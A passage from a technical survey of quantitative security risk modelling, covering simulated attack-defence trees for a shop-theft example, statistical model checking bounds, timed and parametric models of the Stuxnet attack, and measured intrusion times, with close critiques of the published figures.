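| Infiltrate management | 0.5 | 3.5 | 70 |
| Order replacement tags | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Break authentication | 0.6 | 4.25 | 85 |

Jensen and colleagues print a cost formula that divides by the rate. This must be a slip, because it would make the free step infinitely expensive. In their slides for the same paper, they multiply the rate by the duration, as one would expect.

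### One simulated run

In the home device model, every node of the tree had its own automaton. Here the formula encodes the nodes, and three stochastic timed automata represent the defender, the attacker, and an environment that determines whether each action works. Each automaton that can act draws a random delay, the one with the shortest delay moves, and the others react to its move. In this model only the attacker's actions take time, so no other automaton's delay competes with the attacker's.

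A run goes as follows:

1. The defender picks one of the 16 possible sets of defences, all equally likely, and does nothing more.
2. The attacker picks an action that has not yet succeeded. Actions with a higher weight are more likely.
3. The attacker draws a duration from the action's interval, with all values equally likely, and pays for that time.
4. The environment draws success or failure.
5. If the formula is now true, the attack has succeeded. If not, the attacker returns to step 2 and may retry an action that failed.

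The run also ends when the time limit passes or when the attacker can't afford any remaining action.

Suppose that the shop has trick training and the threat to fire, and that actions take between 0 and 20 units. One possible run is:

| Action | Duration | Cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribe the employee | 12 | 60 | Succeeds |
| Send false tags | 7 | 17.50 | Succeeds, but trick training makes it useless |
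| Identify an employee | 9 | 36 | Fails |
| Identify an employee | 5 | 20 | Succeeds |

The formula becomes true after 33 units of time, at a cost of 133.50. This run counts as a success if the time limit is 50 units. If the limit is 10 units, it counts as a failure with a cost of 50, because the thief is still working on the bribe when time runs out.

This thief has bribed someone before knowing whom to bribe. This can happen because an "and" in a logical formula has no order, and the attacker may choose any action that hasn't succeeded yet. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge the problem and leave it for future work. A guard that allows the bribe only after the thief has identified whom to bribe would fix it.

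The missing order of steps probably distorts the results less here than in the bank robbery, where the AND gate let steps run in parallel. The shop thief does one thing at a time and needs the same number of attempts at identifying and at bribing in either order. A guard that enforced the order would mainly change how often the thief tries something else before the identification succeeds.

### A thrifty attacker without a plan

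The attacker profile determines the weights in step 2. Jensen and colleagues call theirs "cost-preserving", because it favours actions that leave most of the budget intact. If B is the budget, c the money already spent, r the action's cost per unit of time and d its longest possible duration, the weight is

W = (B − (c + r × d)) / B

An action the attacker might not be able to afford has weight zero. The attacker chooses each action with a probability equal to that action's share of the total weight.

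With a budget of 1,000, there is a 12.1% chance that the thief's first action is to threaten someone and a 13.5% chance that it is to order replacement tags. If the thief has spent 850 and nothing has worked, these chances are 8.1% and 24.4%. The thief therefore chooses almost uniformly at random while there is plenty of money, and later prefers to order tags because it is free, even though this is useless without infiltrating the management. The weights don't depend on whether an action helps to make the formula true.

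How the thief chooses actions greatly affects the result, even when the tree and the success chances of the actions stay the same. With durations between 0 and 20, a thief who chooses every available action with equal probability has a 13% chance of success within 10 time units. A thief who only threatens people has a 38% chance.

Jensen and colleagues can multiply each action's weight by a "likelyness" parameter to represent other preferences. They estimated the expected cost for four settings, with 30 runs each and a time limit of 1,000:

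| Parameters | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| All 1 | 229 ± 35 |
| All 1,500 | 208 ± 33 |
| Threaten 1,500, all others 1 | 120 ± 20 |
| Threaten and bribe 1,500, all others 1 | 102 ± 20 |

Only the ratios between the parameters matter, so "all 1" and "all 1,500" describe the same attacker, and the difference of 21 between their results is due to chance. The thief who nearly always threatens spends about half as much as the one meant to be thrifty.

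The third row also helps to estimate the missing durations. A threat works 70% of the time, so the thief needs 1.43 attempts on average. If an attempt lasted 10 units on average, as in the version by Mediouni and colleagues, the expected cost would be 71. A cost of 120 implies an average of about 17 units, so the actions probably took longer in the 2017 experiments.

Another way to avoid an attacker with no plan is to draw the attacker's behaviour in a separate diagram. *Quantitative Security Risk Modeling and Analysis with RisQFLan* (ter Beek, Legay and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that lets the analyst do this for each type of attacker, such as an insider or an unskilled hacker. In its example, a bank thief can open the vault only after learning the combination and getting to the vault.

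### How many runs are enough

UPPAAL SMC, the branch of UPPAAL for statistical model checking, estimates the probability of success from many such runs. By the Hoeffding bound, the estimate is within ε of the true probability with confidence 1 − α if the number of runs is at least

n = ln(2/α) / (2ε²)

This gives 738 runs for ±0.05 at 95% confidence, and about 18,400 for ±0.01. The figure of 9,600 in the first section comes from the normal approximation, which is accurate for samples of that size but doesn't give a strict guarantee. PRISM, another model checker, offers a method based on the same kind of bound as Hoeffding's.

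The Hoeffding bound requires more simulation runs than necessary when the probability is close to 0 or 1. UPPAAL instead uses the exact Clopper-Pearson interval for yes-or-no outcomes and stops as soon as the interval is narrow enough, according to the manual page *Confidence Intervals*. A shop that only needs to know whether its risk exceeds 10% can have UPPAAL test that directly, which UPPAAL's *Semantics of the Statistical Queries* describes as more efficient than estimating the probability.

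Estimating the probability of a rare attack still takes many simulation runs. If an attack succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing no success in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. So 3,000 runs with no success show only that p is probably below one in a thousand. Estimating p to within a tenth of its value takes about 384/p runs, or 384 million for a one-in-a-million attack. A tutorial by Larsen and Legay covers extensions of statistical model checking for such rare events.

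### More time, lower cost?

Jensen and colleagues ran the cost-preserving attacker with five time limits, against randomly chosen defences, and estimated each expected cost from 500 runs. The last column of the table below gives the expected cost divided by the probability of success. This is the average amount a thief would spend per successful attack if they started afresh after every failure.

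| Time limit | Probability of success | Expected cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.08 | 34.78 | 435 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 143.28 | 276 |
| 100 | 0.84 | 221.64 | 264 |
| 200 | 0.95 | 192.70 | 203 |
| 400 | 0.95 | 232.75 | 245 |

The expected cost includes failed attacks, so the 34.78 in the first row is mostly the cost of attempts abandoned after 10 units and doesn't mean that attacks are cheap. The cost per success is highest in that row, but very uncertain. Jensen and colleagues don't give margins of error for these probabilities, but UPPAAL's 95% interval for another example in their paper is 0.30 to 0.39. If the 0.08 success probability could be off by five percentage points either way, the cost per success could be anything from about 270 to 1,160.

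The repeated 0.95 may also be the midpoint of an interval rather than a sign of a 5% chance of failure. In the manual's example, 30 successes in a row give an interval from 0.9 to 1. If the 2017 version worked the same way, every run may have succeeded with both of the longer time limits. Alternatively, the thief may have run out of money in some runs. The paper doesn't state the budget, so readers can't tell which explanation is right.

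The drop in expected cost from 221.64 to 192.70 can't be real if the attacker and the budget stayed the same. In each run, the thief stops paying on success or at the time limit. A later limit can therefore only raise a run's cost or leave it unchanged, so it can't lower the average over all runs.

Sampling error seems too small to explain the drop of 29. UPPAAL computes margins for averages from Student's t-distribution, according to UPPAAL's *Verifying Requirements*. The margin of ±35 from 30 runs would shrink to about ±8 with 500 runs, and the margin for the difference between two such averages would be about ±12. Chance would be a reasonable explanation only if the costs of individual runs varied about two and a half times as much as they did in the 30-run experiment.

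These margins are approximate because the sample could be missing a few very expensive runs. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2024) points out that guaranteeing a margin for an average requires a limit on the cost of a single run. Here that limit is 1,000, the cost of 200 units at the highest rate, 5. With 500 runs, the Hoeffding bound then guarantees a margin of ±61, which is too wide to rule out chance. The paper recommends the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality instead, which limits how far the observed distribution of costs can be from the true one.

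A copying error or a different setting for that row therefore seems more likely than chance. The separate experiment with a limit of 1,000 gave 229, close to the value for 400, so the correct figure for 200 is probably between 220 and 235. The row gives a shop owner no good reason to think that a thief with more time will spend less.

### Tuning 256 thieves

Jensen and colleagues also looked for the parameter values that minimize the attack's cost. They set a time limit of 1,000 and allowed each of the eight parameters to be 1 or 150, which gives 2⁸ = 256 settings. The algorithm simulates each setting 10 times, then uses analysis of variance (ANOVA) to test whether the average costs differ by more than chance. If they do, it compares the settings in pairs with Tukey's test and removes the worse ones. It then simulates each remaining setting 10 more times and repeats the tests.

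It found that 64 settings were more expensive and could not distinguish between the other 192. (The paper's description has the algorithm remove the cheaper setting of each pair, but the reported result makes sense only if it removes the more expensive one.)

The paper doesn't list the 64 settings. They may be the ones that give both threats and blackmail the low value, which make up exactly a quarter of all settings. Thieves with those values rarely try threats or blackmail, the two one-step attacks that no defence blocks. If these are the 64, the separation can't be entirely real, because setting every parameter to 1 describes the same attacker as setting every parameter to 150, yet only the first would be among the expensive settings.

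The 192 other settings may not be equally good. The test found no clear difference between them, but more runs might reveal one. Testing again after every 10 runs also gives each setting several chances to be removed through bad luck. The experiment is good evidence that some preferences make the thief do worse, but it doesn't identify the best one.

### What Stratego adds

UPPAAL Stratego searches for a good strategy, which specifies the action to take in each situation, instead of comparing profiles the analyst has written. It uses reinforcement learning, improving its choices by trying them in simulations. The analyst can then repeat the usual queries under that strategy (UPPAAL, *Syntax of Statistical Queries*). Unlike UPPAAL CORA's lowest-cost run, a Stratego strategy must have a low average cost over successes and failures that the attacker doesn't control.

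Mediouni and colleagues object that a Stratego strategy can also choose how long actions take, although someone guessing a password can't decide how long it will take. They use a genetic algorithm that starts with random sets of action probabilities, combines and alters them, and keeps those that do best in simulation. They compare the costs it finds with the Stratego results of Gadyatskaya and colleagues for all 16 sets of defences.

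With fixed costs per attempt, we can work out the true minimum by hand. Repeating an action that costs c and works with probability p until it succeeds costs c/p on average. Sending false tags costs 50/0.5 = 100, bribery costs 80/0.8 + 100/0.7 = 243, and threatening someone costs 700/0.7 = 1,000. Switching between routes doesn't help, because a failure doesn't make any other action cheaper or more likely to work. The minimum is therefore the cost of the cheapest route that the defences leave open.

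| Defences | Cheapest route | True minimum | Stratego | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | False tags | 100 | 111 | 96 |
| Trick training | Bribery | 243 | 299 | 238 |
| Trick training, threat to fire, authentication | Bribery | 243 | 411 | 238 |
| Trick training, threat to fire, security training | Threats or blackmail | 1,000 | 1,001 | 967 |
| All four | Threats or blackmail | 1,000 | 1,038 | 968 |

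In these rows, Stratego's costs are 0.1% to 69% above the minimum, so the strategy it finds is sometimes much more expensive than the best one. A defender who relied on these costs would overestimate what the thief has to spend, which is more dangerous than underestimating it.

The genetic algorithm's costs are 2–4% below the minimum possible for strategies that almost always succeed, as these do. This is probably because the algorithm keeps strategies whose simulated costs were low by chance. Mediouni and colleagues count the whole gap between the two methods as an improvement. In the fourth row, they report a 3% improvement over a Stratego result that was already practically optimal. Running new simulations of the winning strategy to estimate its cost would have removed this bias.

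The table also shows that some defences help only in combination. Security training and the threat to fire achieve nothing while the thief can send false tags for 100. Trick training alone raises the minimum cost to 243, and adding the other two raises it to 1,000. A shop that started with no defences and tested each one alone would discard two of the three it needs. Mediouni and colleagues avoid this by starting with all the defences and removing the least useful. They drop only authentication, because trick training already blocks the route it protects.

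These results depend on the price assigned to a threat, which better optimisation cannot determine. At the 2017 rates, and if all actions last equally long on average, threatening someone costs only 43% more than sending false tags. The full set of defences then raises the thief's minimum cost by 43%, compared with a tenfold increase at the 2018 prices.

### A defender who reacts

In all these experiments, the shop chooses its defences once, before the attack. Jensen and colleagues consider this more realistic than a defender who actively works against the attacker, though they also list countermeasures during the attack as future work. Their view is reasonable for some defences, such as staff training, which a shop does before a thief arrives.

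But if the defender never reacts, failure does the attacker almost no harm. The thief loses some time and money on a failed threat, and the next threat is just as likely to work. Given enough time and money, every action that can succeed eventually does. In reality, an employee who has refused a bribe may call the police.

Suppose that each attempt works with probability p, and that after each failure the defender notices and ends the attack with probability q. The probability that the attacker eventually succeeds is

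p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − q))

If q is 0.5, a threat that works on 70% of attempts eventually succeeds in 82% of attacks instead of all of them. An action that works on 10% of attempts succeeds in 18%. Reacting to failures therefore helps most against attacks that need many attempts, and a model with a passive defender overestimates the success of these attacks the most.

Hermanns and colleagues introduced a model with an active defender in *The Value of Attack-Defence Diagrams* (2016). The outcome starts undecided, and the attacker and defender compete to make it a successful attack or a successful defence. Countermeasures take time and can run during the attack, so the two sides really do race. Both sides can also become more skilled by learning from earlier steps, whereas the shop thief's tenth attempt is no better than the first. Hermanns and colleagues also translate the diagrams into stochastic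 timed automata, so simulation can estimate costs and chances of success in the same way.

The drawback is a more complicated diagram. Jensen and colleagues complain that users have to think about details such as reset gates. Their own method accepts an ordinary attack-defence tree and generates the automata with a script. *Transformation of Attack-Defense Trees into 2-player Game Automata* (Fedorov, 2025) also automates the translation, but produces a two-player game.

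RisQFLan takes a middle course, in which the analyst draws a tree and adds the probability that the defender detects each kind of attempt, whether or not it succeeds. In the bank example, an attempt to blow up the vault always triggers a lockdown, which reduces the robbers' chance of success by 30%. The robbers can disable the lockdown if they first get a laser cutter.

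## Stuxnet: which steps matter when the rates are guesses

The shop thief is invented, so the simulations can't be compared with a real theft. Stuxnet was a real attack by a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at the uranium enrichment plant in Natanz, Iran. The worm spread between Windows computers until it reached one used to program the plant's controllers, the small Siemens computers that ran the centrifuges. It then replaced the controllers' code so that the centrifuges ran at harmful speeds while the operators saw normal readings. Researchers have built two timed models of this attack, and in both they had to guess most of the durations.

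### A Markov process with triggers

Bouissou, Kriaa and Pietre-Cambacedes (2012), in *Modeling the Stuxnet attack with BDMP*, used a Boolean-logic-driven Markov process, the reliability method that Piètre-Cambacédès and Bouissou had adapted to security two years earlier. Kriaa (2016), in *Joint Safety and Security Modeling for Risk Assessment in Cyber Physical Systems*, describes the model in detail. The diagram looks like an attack tree, but arrows called triggers keep parts of it idle until other parts have succeeded, much like a SEQ gate. It has three kinds of leaves:

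- attacker actions, which take an exponentially distributed time;
- timed events outside the attacker's control, such as an employee plugging in an infected USB stick, which also take an exponentially distributed time;
- instantaneous events, such as exploiting a Windows flaw, which succeed or fail at once with a given probability.

*Various Ways to Quantify BDMPs* (Bouissou, Khan and colleagues, 2020) points out that a BDMP grows in proportion to the system, while the Markov chain behind it grows exponentially. Kriaa's software therefore never builds the whole chain. It follows each sequence of steps that leads to the goal and adds up the probabilities. For Stuxnet it finds 24 sequences, one for each combination of three ways for the USB stick to infect a computer, four ways to get administrator rights and two ways for the worm to update itself.

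Kriaa estimated the durations with some help from reports by security consultants. The slowest steps are these:

| Step | Mean duration |
|---|---|
| An employee plugs in an infected USB stick | 2 days |
| The worm reaches a PC that programs controllers | 15 days |
| It collects data (300-series controllers) | 1 month |
| It intercepts signals (400-series controllers) | 1 month |
| It modifies the output signals (400-series controllers) | 1 day |

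The rate printed for intercepting signals, 8.36 × 10⁻⁷ per second, gives a mean time of 14 days instead of a month. The rate for collecting data is 3.86 × 10⁻⁷, which does give a month, so someone probably swapped the 3 and the 8 in the first rate.

For a plant with 400-series controllers, the probability of success levels off at 0.6 after about six months. This limit doesn't depend on the durations at all, because a timed step always finishes eventually. It comes from the instantaneous events:

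0.75 × 0.925 × 0.99¹⁵ = 0.597

The first factor is the chance that at least one of two USB flaws works, if each works half the time. The second is the chance of getting administrator rights. The user already has them with probability 0.7, and otherwise the worm tries two more flaws that each work half the time. The last factor covers 15 steps that Kriaa considers almost certain, each with a probability of 0.99.

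The result is very sensitive to the value given to those 15 steps. If "almost certain" meant 0.95 instead of 0.99, the result would fall from 0.60 to 0.32. If no user ever had administrator rights, it would fall only to 0.48. Yet 0.99 is a default that probably received less thought than the other values.

The first factor also seems too high. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, compares the versions of the worm that the security company Symantec recovered. The 2009 version spread from USB sticks through Windows' autorun feature, and the 2010 versions used a flaw in shortcut files instead. No version had both, so the first factor should be 0.5 and the total 0.40.

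### Ranking the steps

Arnold and colleagues turned this model into an attack tree with 14 leaves. They left out the instantaneous events, so their success curve rises towards 1 instead of 0.6. Their plot ends at 140 days, when success is practically certain. Kriaa dismisses attack trees for Stuxnet because an ordinary one would start all the timed steps at once, but the SEQ gates in this tree avoid that problem by running steps in order.

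To find out which step matters most, they changed the speed of one leaf at a time and recomputed the whole curve. The 15 calculations, one for each of the 14 leaves plus the original, took 17 seconds in total. The table shows how many percentage points each change adds to the probability of success.

| Step, with its rate doubled | After 20 days | After 40 days | After 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
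| Infecting the control PC | +7.4 | +17.6 | +17.6 |
| Collecting data | +2.5 | +15.1 | +16.3 |
| Intercepting signals | +3.2 | +12.3 | +8.0 |
| Getting in by USB stick | +1.0 | +2.3 | +1.2 |
| Damaging the centrifuges | +0.8 | +1.5 | +0.7 |
| Modifying the output signals | +0.5 | +0.7 | +0.3 |

No other step adds more than 0.3 points. The paper's text describes doubling each step's expected duration, but the caption describes doubling its rate. The caption must be right, because slowing a step can't make the attack more likely to succeed by a given day.

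The figures in the last column are doubtful. If the two types of controller are alternatives under an OR gate, the printed leaf distributions imply that about 91% of attacks succeed by day 60 with no step sped up, so a speed-up could add at most about 9 points, not 17.6. Collecting data also adds twice as much as intercepting signals, which is strange because the two steps have the same distribution and similar places in the tree. Infecting the control PC still plausibly ranks first, because every attack has to wait for that step, whichever controller the plant has.

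Arnold and colleagues conclude that defenders should prioritize the top three steps. But defenders want to slow steps down, and the effect of speeding a step up can be a misleading guide to the effect of slowing it down. Suppose an attacker needs 15 days to reach a control PC and then tries two alternatives in parallel, each with an exponentially distributed duration and a mean of 30 days. The faster of the two takes 15 days on average.

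| Step changed | Twice as fast | Half as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the control PC | 7.5 days saved | 15 days lost |
| One of the two alternatives | 5 days saved | 5 days lost |

The first step is 1.5 times as important as an alternative when each becomes faster, but three times as important when each becomes slower.

The OR gate is questionable here because it lets the worm try both attacks and counts the faster one, when in fact the plant's hardware determined which attack code could run. Kriaa's model accordingly has a switch for the type of controller. In a plant with only 400-series controllers, slowing the data collection would not delay the attack, even though that step ranks second in the table.

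The ranking also depends on the guessed durations. The time needed to damage the centrifuges follows an Erlang distribution with 20 phases and a mean of one day, which makes it look quite predictable. But Kriaa writes that the worm could spend several months wearing the machines down. If the mean were three months, this step would be by far the slowest and probably the most important in the table.

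### The model's 140 days and the actual operation

Symantec's researchers reconstructed much of the operation from the worm's files. Each copy of Stuxnet recorded the time of every infection that led to it, and their *Stuxnet Dossier* traces about 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones at five organisations.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2005 | The attackers register the first command servers |
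| November 2007 | Someone submits version 0.5 to a public malware scanner |
| June 2009 | The attackers finish version 1.001 and infect a first target 12 hours later |
| March and April 2010 | They release two more versions |
| June 2010 | The antivirus company VirusBlokAda reports the worm |

Stuxnet was discovered 360 days after the June 2009 version and more than four and a half years after the first server registration. Kriaa compares the model's six months with the 360 days and finds it shorter but of the same order of magnitude. Kriaa offers two explanations for the difference: the chosen rates were rather high, and the worm was discovered only after it had done its damage.

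This is weak support for the model, because the two periods cover different things. The modelled period runs from when the worm is ready to when centrifuges fail, whereas the worm could be discovered long after the first success or before any. Neither period includes the work of preparing the attack. Symantec estimates that the attackers may have needed six months and five to ten core developers to build and test the worm, and they first needed the design documents of the control system.

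The attackers also made repeated attempts, infecting one organisation three times and another twice. In the Markov process, a failed instantaneous event ends the attack, which is why the curve levels off at 0.6. If a second attempt were independent of the first, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 0.84. But some failures would recur, for example if the plant didn't have the controllers that the worm was designed to attack.

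The files provide some evidence about single steps. The ten initial infections came 12 hours to 28 days after the attackers compiled the worm, with an average of 19 days. (Symantec gives a median of 26 days, but the median of the printed times is 24.) Both models assume that an infected USB stick gets in after two days on average. The measured times cover a slightly different step, because they include preparation and delivery, and three of them come from one USB stick that someone plugged into three computers. But if the first infection does take 19 days on average, doubling its rate saves 9.5 days instead of one. That is more than the 7.5 days saved by infecting the control PC faster, so the USB step could move from fourth place to first.

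The worm's code partly set another duration. According to Kriaa, the 300-series attack collected data for between 13 days and three months. An exponential distribution with a mean of 30 days puts 40% of cases outside this range, most of them below 13 days. The Erlang distribution with three phases that Arnold and colleagues use puts only 15% outside it. McDonald and colleagues found that the attack code in the earlier version 0.5 waited for the enrichment process to settle, which could take about 30 days. A guard on a clock could represent such a wait better than either distribution.

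### When the rate itself is uncertain

An analyst who doesn't know a step's rate might calculate an average and use that. This can go badly wrong. Suppose that the rate is equally likely to be 1 or 0.01 per day, perhaps because the analyst doesn't know whether the attacker already has a working exploit. The probability that the step finishes within a day is

½(1 − e⁻¹) + ½(1 − e^(−0.01)) = 0.32

The mean duration is the average of 1 day and 100 days, which is 50.5 days. An exponential distribution with this mean gives a probability of 0.02 for a break-in on the first day, which underestimates the risk by a factor of 16. Averaging the rates instead gives 0.505 per day and a probability of 0.40, which is too high.

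The error later changes direction. After a year, the step is still unfinished in 1.3% of cases, whereas the exponential distribution with a mean of 50.5 days gives 0.07%. Uncertainty about the rate therefore makes both very fast and very slow attacks more likely than one would expect from the average duration alone.

It also removes the memoryless property. If the step hasn't finished after five days, the chance that the rate is the fast one drops from 50% to 0.7%, and the expected remaining time rises from 50.5 days to 99. Each possible rate is still constant, but the analyst learns which one is more likely as time passes.

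The entropy argument for the exponential distribution doesn't help here, because it assumes that the analyst knows the mean. A common way to represent a rate that could take any positive value is a gamma distribution, with density

g(λ) = bᵃ λᵃ⁻¹ e^(−bλ) / Γ(a)

Here a sets the shape, b has the unit of time, and Γ(a) is the constant that makes the total probability 1. Given λ, the step lasts longer than t with probability e^(−λt). Averaging this over all possible rates gives

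P(T > t) = (bᵃ / Γ(a)) ∫₀^∞ λᵃ⁻¹ e^(−(b+t)λ) dλ

The integral has the same form as the one that defines the gamma distribution, with b + t in place of b, so it equals Γ(a) / (b + t)ᵃ. This leaves

P(T > t) = (b / (b + t))ᵃ

This is a Lomax distribution, a type of Pareto distribution. Its tail falls as a power of t, much more slowly than the exponential tail of any finite-state Markov chain. Its mean is b / (a − 1) if a is greater than 1, and infinite otherwise.

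For the control PC in the Stuxnet model, a = 2 and b = 15 days keep the mean at 15 days. With these values, the right mean for this step has a 90% chance of lying between about 3 and 42 days, which is not an extreme amount of uncertainty.

| Duration of the step | Exponential, mean 15 days | Uncertain rate, mean 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 days | 18% | 31% |
| Over 60 days | 1.8% | 4.0% |
| Over 150 days | 0.005% | 0.8% |

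If the worm hasn't reached a control PC after 60 days, the expected remaining time is 75 days instead of 15. With a = 1 the mean would be infinite, but half of all attempts would still finish within b days. An analyst with this much uncertainty should report the median or the chance of success by a deadline.

When several attackers try the same step, the chance that at least one finishes in time depends on whether the rate varies between attackers or is the same for all of them but unknown to the analyst. Suppose ten attackers each try a step whose rate is equally likely to be 1 or 0.01 per day. If each attacker's rate is independent of the others', the chance that at least one finishes within a day is 98%. If all ten have the same rate, the chance is 55%. For a single attacker, the chance is 32% in both cases.

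### Skill affects many steps at once

The sensitivity table changes one rate at a time, but a skilled attacker is probably faster at many steps. If skill multiplies every rate by the same factor s, the new curve is F(st), which the analyst can read off the old curve F(t).

If the attacker's skill is uncertain, the steps are no longer independent, as the gate rules assume, and the error can be large. Take steps whose rates are again either 1 or 0.01 per day. In one case, the attacker has a separate draw for each step, and in the other, one draw decides the rate of all of them. These are the chances of success within a day:

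| Gate | Separate draws | One shared draw |
|---|---|---|
| AND, two steps | 10% | 20% |
| SEQ, two steps | 7% | 13% |
| OR, two steps | 54% | 44% |
| AND, ten steps | 0.001% | 0.5% |

With ten steps, a defender who multiplies the probabilities as if they were independent makes the attack look more than 400 times less likely than it is, because a capable attacker may be fast at all ten. For an OR gate, assuming independence makes the attack look more likely than it is.

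Not every rate should rise with the attacker's skill. Stuxnet's programmers couldn't have made an employee plug in a USB stick sooner by writing better code. *Consistent and Compatible Modelling of Cyber Intrusions and Incident Response* (2025) notes that the manual steps in Stuxnet were actions by the victim, and suggests that models should mark whether the attacker or the victim performs such a step. Kriaa's distinction between attacker actions and timed events already allows this, so an analyst could apply a shared skill factor only to the attacker actions.

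An analyst can account for uncertainty in all the rates by repeatedly drawing a random set of rates and calculating the success curve. Each calculation takes about a second for the Stuxnet chain, so a thousand take less than 20 minutes. The spread of the curves shows how much the result depends on the guessed rates, and averaging the curves would hide this.

### Formulas in place of numbers

Random draws still require a distribution for each unknown rate. Parametric model checking avoids this by keeping the rates as symbols. The model checkers PRISM and Storm can do this for Markov chains and return a formula for the probability of eventually reaching a state or for the mean time to reach it.

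The method removes the intermediate states one by one. If the attacker can go from u to s and then from s to w, the software deletes s and adds

p(u, s) × p(s, w) / (1 − p(s, s))

to the probability of going from u to w. The division accounts for any number of loops from s back to itself. The calculation uses only the four basic operations of arithmetic, so the result is a rational function, meaning one polynomial divided by another. The probability of success by a given day is usually not rational, because it contains terms such as e^(−λt).

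The forgetful attacker in the Unix study shows the benefit. Let a be the rate of the direct attack, d the rate of entering the detour, and e the rate of reaching the target from there. The mean time is

(d + e) / (e × (a + d))

With the earlier values of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.01 per day, this gives 84 days. Without the detour the mean is 1/a, so the detour raises the mean exactly when e is less than a. The value of d affects the size of the change but not its direction, so an analyst who has no idea how fast the attacker finds the detour can still tell whether this measure will be misleading.

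Such formulas can become very long when a model has many states and unknown rates. They are most useful if the analyst keeps only the uncertain rates as symbols and uses numbers for the rest.

### Constraints on time and cost

Timed automata can have unknown constants too. In the burglary automaton of the first section, suppose the burglar must wait outside for at least p days instead of one, then spend at least two days inside, and must finish within four days. An ordinary model checker needs a value for p to determine whether the burglar can finish in time, while a parametric one leaves p unknown and returns the condition under which he can, p ≤ 2.

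*Parametric analyses of attack-fault trees* (André, Lime and colleagues, 2019) applies this to trees that combine attacks with accidental failures. It again gives every leaf and gate its own automaton, here a parametric weighted timed automaton, whose weights record quantities such as the attacker's cost or the damage to the victim. Unlike a priced timed automaton, it adds no cost for waiting, but it can track several weights at once. When a step succeeds, its automaton passes its weights to its parent, and the top automaton compares the totals with parameters for total time and cost.

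The model checker IMITATOR then searches for every way to reach the top of the tree. It stores linear inequalities over the clocks, weights and parameters instead of fixed values. It returns a list of constraints, and the attack can succeed if the parameter values satisfy at least one of them.

The first case study is the home device tree from an earlier section, with somewhat different prices. André and colleagues leave open the cost of finding a cable port and the maximum time for breaking the wireless keys. One constraint describes the attack by cable:

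total cost = port cost + $180, total time = 11.5 hours

It applies when breaking the keys may take 11.5 hours or more. Another describes the wireless attack, which costs $232 and takes at least 11.5 hours and at most 1.5 hours more than the maximum key-breaking time.

André and colleagues suggest that a smart attacker would choose the cable regardless of time and resources. Their constraints don't quite support this, because the cable is cheaper only if finding a port costs less than $52. This threshold is more useful to the homeowner than either total, because making ports harder to find raises the attacker's minimum cost only until finding one costs $52. After that, the minimum rises only if the wireless connection also becomes more expensive.

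The second case study concerns the explosion of a SpaceX Falcon 9 rocket in September 2016. In the tree, either a manufacturing defect or solid oxygen can compromise a pressure vessel inside the helium tank, and a saboteur could have introduced the oxygen. The parameters include the saboteur's cost and the damage from a defective part. One constraint corresponds to a sabotage that takes 6 time units and costs the same as planting the oxygen. Others correspond to explosions without an attacker, where the attack cost is zero.

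André and colleagues conclude that an accident is more likely because sabotage would be expensive. But their constraint allows any cost from zero upwards, and they assume that SpaceX's security made the cost high. The tree also contains no probabilities, and an expensive attack can still be likely if someone wants it enough. The constraints show which explanations are possible under which conditions, but not which is more probable.

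The calculations took 1 to 9 seconds with four parameters, but other models may take longer. For parametric timed automata in general, the problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can determine in every case whether some choice of parameters lets the automaton reach a given location. André and colleagues avoid this because their trees have no shared nodes and their automata have no loops, so the search always finishes and gives an exact result. A model in which the attacker can retry a failed step, such as the shop thief model, contains a loop, so the search may not finish.

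The follow-up by André, Lime and colleagues (2021) adds countermeasures. Arcile and André compare methods for translating attack trees to timed automata, and none of these methods handles both probabilities and unknown parameters. An analyst therefore has to choose between computing the chance of success for given rates and finding the conditions under which success is possible.

Arias and colleagues use the parametric approach from the defender's side, deriving constraints such as the longest time a defence can take and still block an attack. A defender can compare this limit with response times measured in a drill, which are much easier to obtain than an attacker's rates.

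## Measured intrusions: how long attack steps take

Attackers' rates are harder to obtain than response times, but some measurements exist. Researchers have observed volunteers attacking a system, and companies that investigate break-ins use logs to reconstruct what the attacker did and when. Few of the resulting figures can be used directly for a leaf, because most are times for something other than a single attack step.

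### Students attacking a computer system

*Security intrusion process* (1997) describes how researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden invited undergraduates to attack a distributed computer system and recorded their activity continuously. In *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, Jonsson and Olovsson (1997) used data from such experiments to propose that attackers go through a learning phase, a standard attack phase and an innovative attack phase. They expect attackers to succeed much more often in the standard attack phase than in the other two. In the data, the times between breaches in the standard attack phase were exponentially distributed.

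Littlewood and colleagues had wanted experiments to settle whether the hazard rises or falls. If the Chalmers hypothesis is right, the hazard rises after the learning phase, stays roughly constant for a while and then drops.

An exponential leaf is therefore reasonable for an attacker who knows the standard methods and faces a system where they work. It is a poor fit for a beginner. Suppose a student needs 20 hours to learn the methods and then an average of four hours for a breach. An exponential leaf with the same total mean of 24 hours gives a 34% chance of success within the first ten hours, even though the student would still be learning. The exponential result also doesn't cover systems so well protected that only new methods work, which is the most important case for a valuable target.

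The experiment timed breaches of any kind, whereas a leaf usually stands for one particular action. An attacker who can use any of ten flaws will succeed sooner than one who needs a specific flaw.

### An estimate from counted flaws

Most organisations can't invite students to attack their systems. McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005), in *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, calculate a mean time from the number of known flaws on a computer instead. They developed the formula for an industrial control system, and it distinguishes three situations:

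- The attacker has a ready-made exploit, meaning a program or method that takes advantage of a flaw. The attack then takes one working day on average.
- The computer has a flaw the attacker could use, but the attacker must first find or write an exploit. Each flaw tried takes 5.8 days, the average time in 2004 between the announcement of a flaw and the release of exploit code.
- None of the known flaws is usable, so the attacker waits for a new one. One appears every 30.42 days on average, and the exploit takes another 5.8 days.

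Only the first of these durations is based on timed intrusions. In the Chalmers experiments, a team of two needed about four hours per breach. McQueen and colleagues weren't sure whether that meant four hours in total or four hours each, and "somewhat arbitrarily" chose eight hours.

The mean time to compromise is

T = P₁t₁ + (1 − P₁)(1 − u)t₂ + (1 − P₁)u t₃

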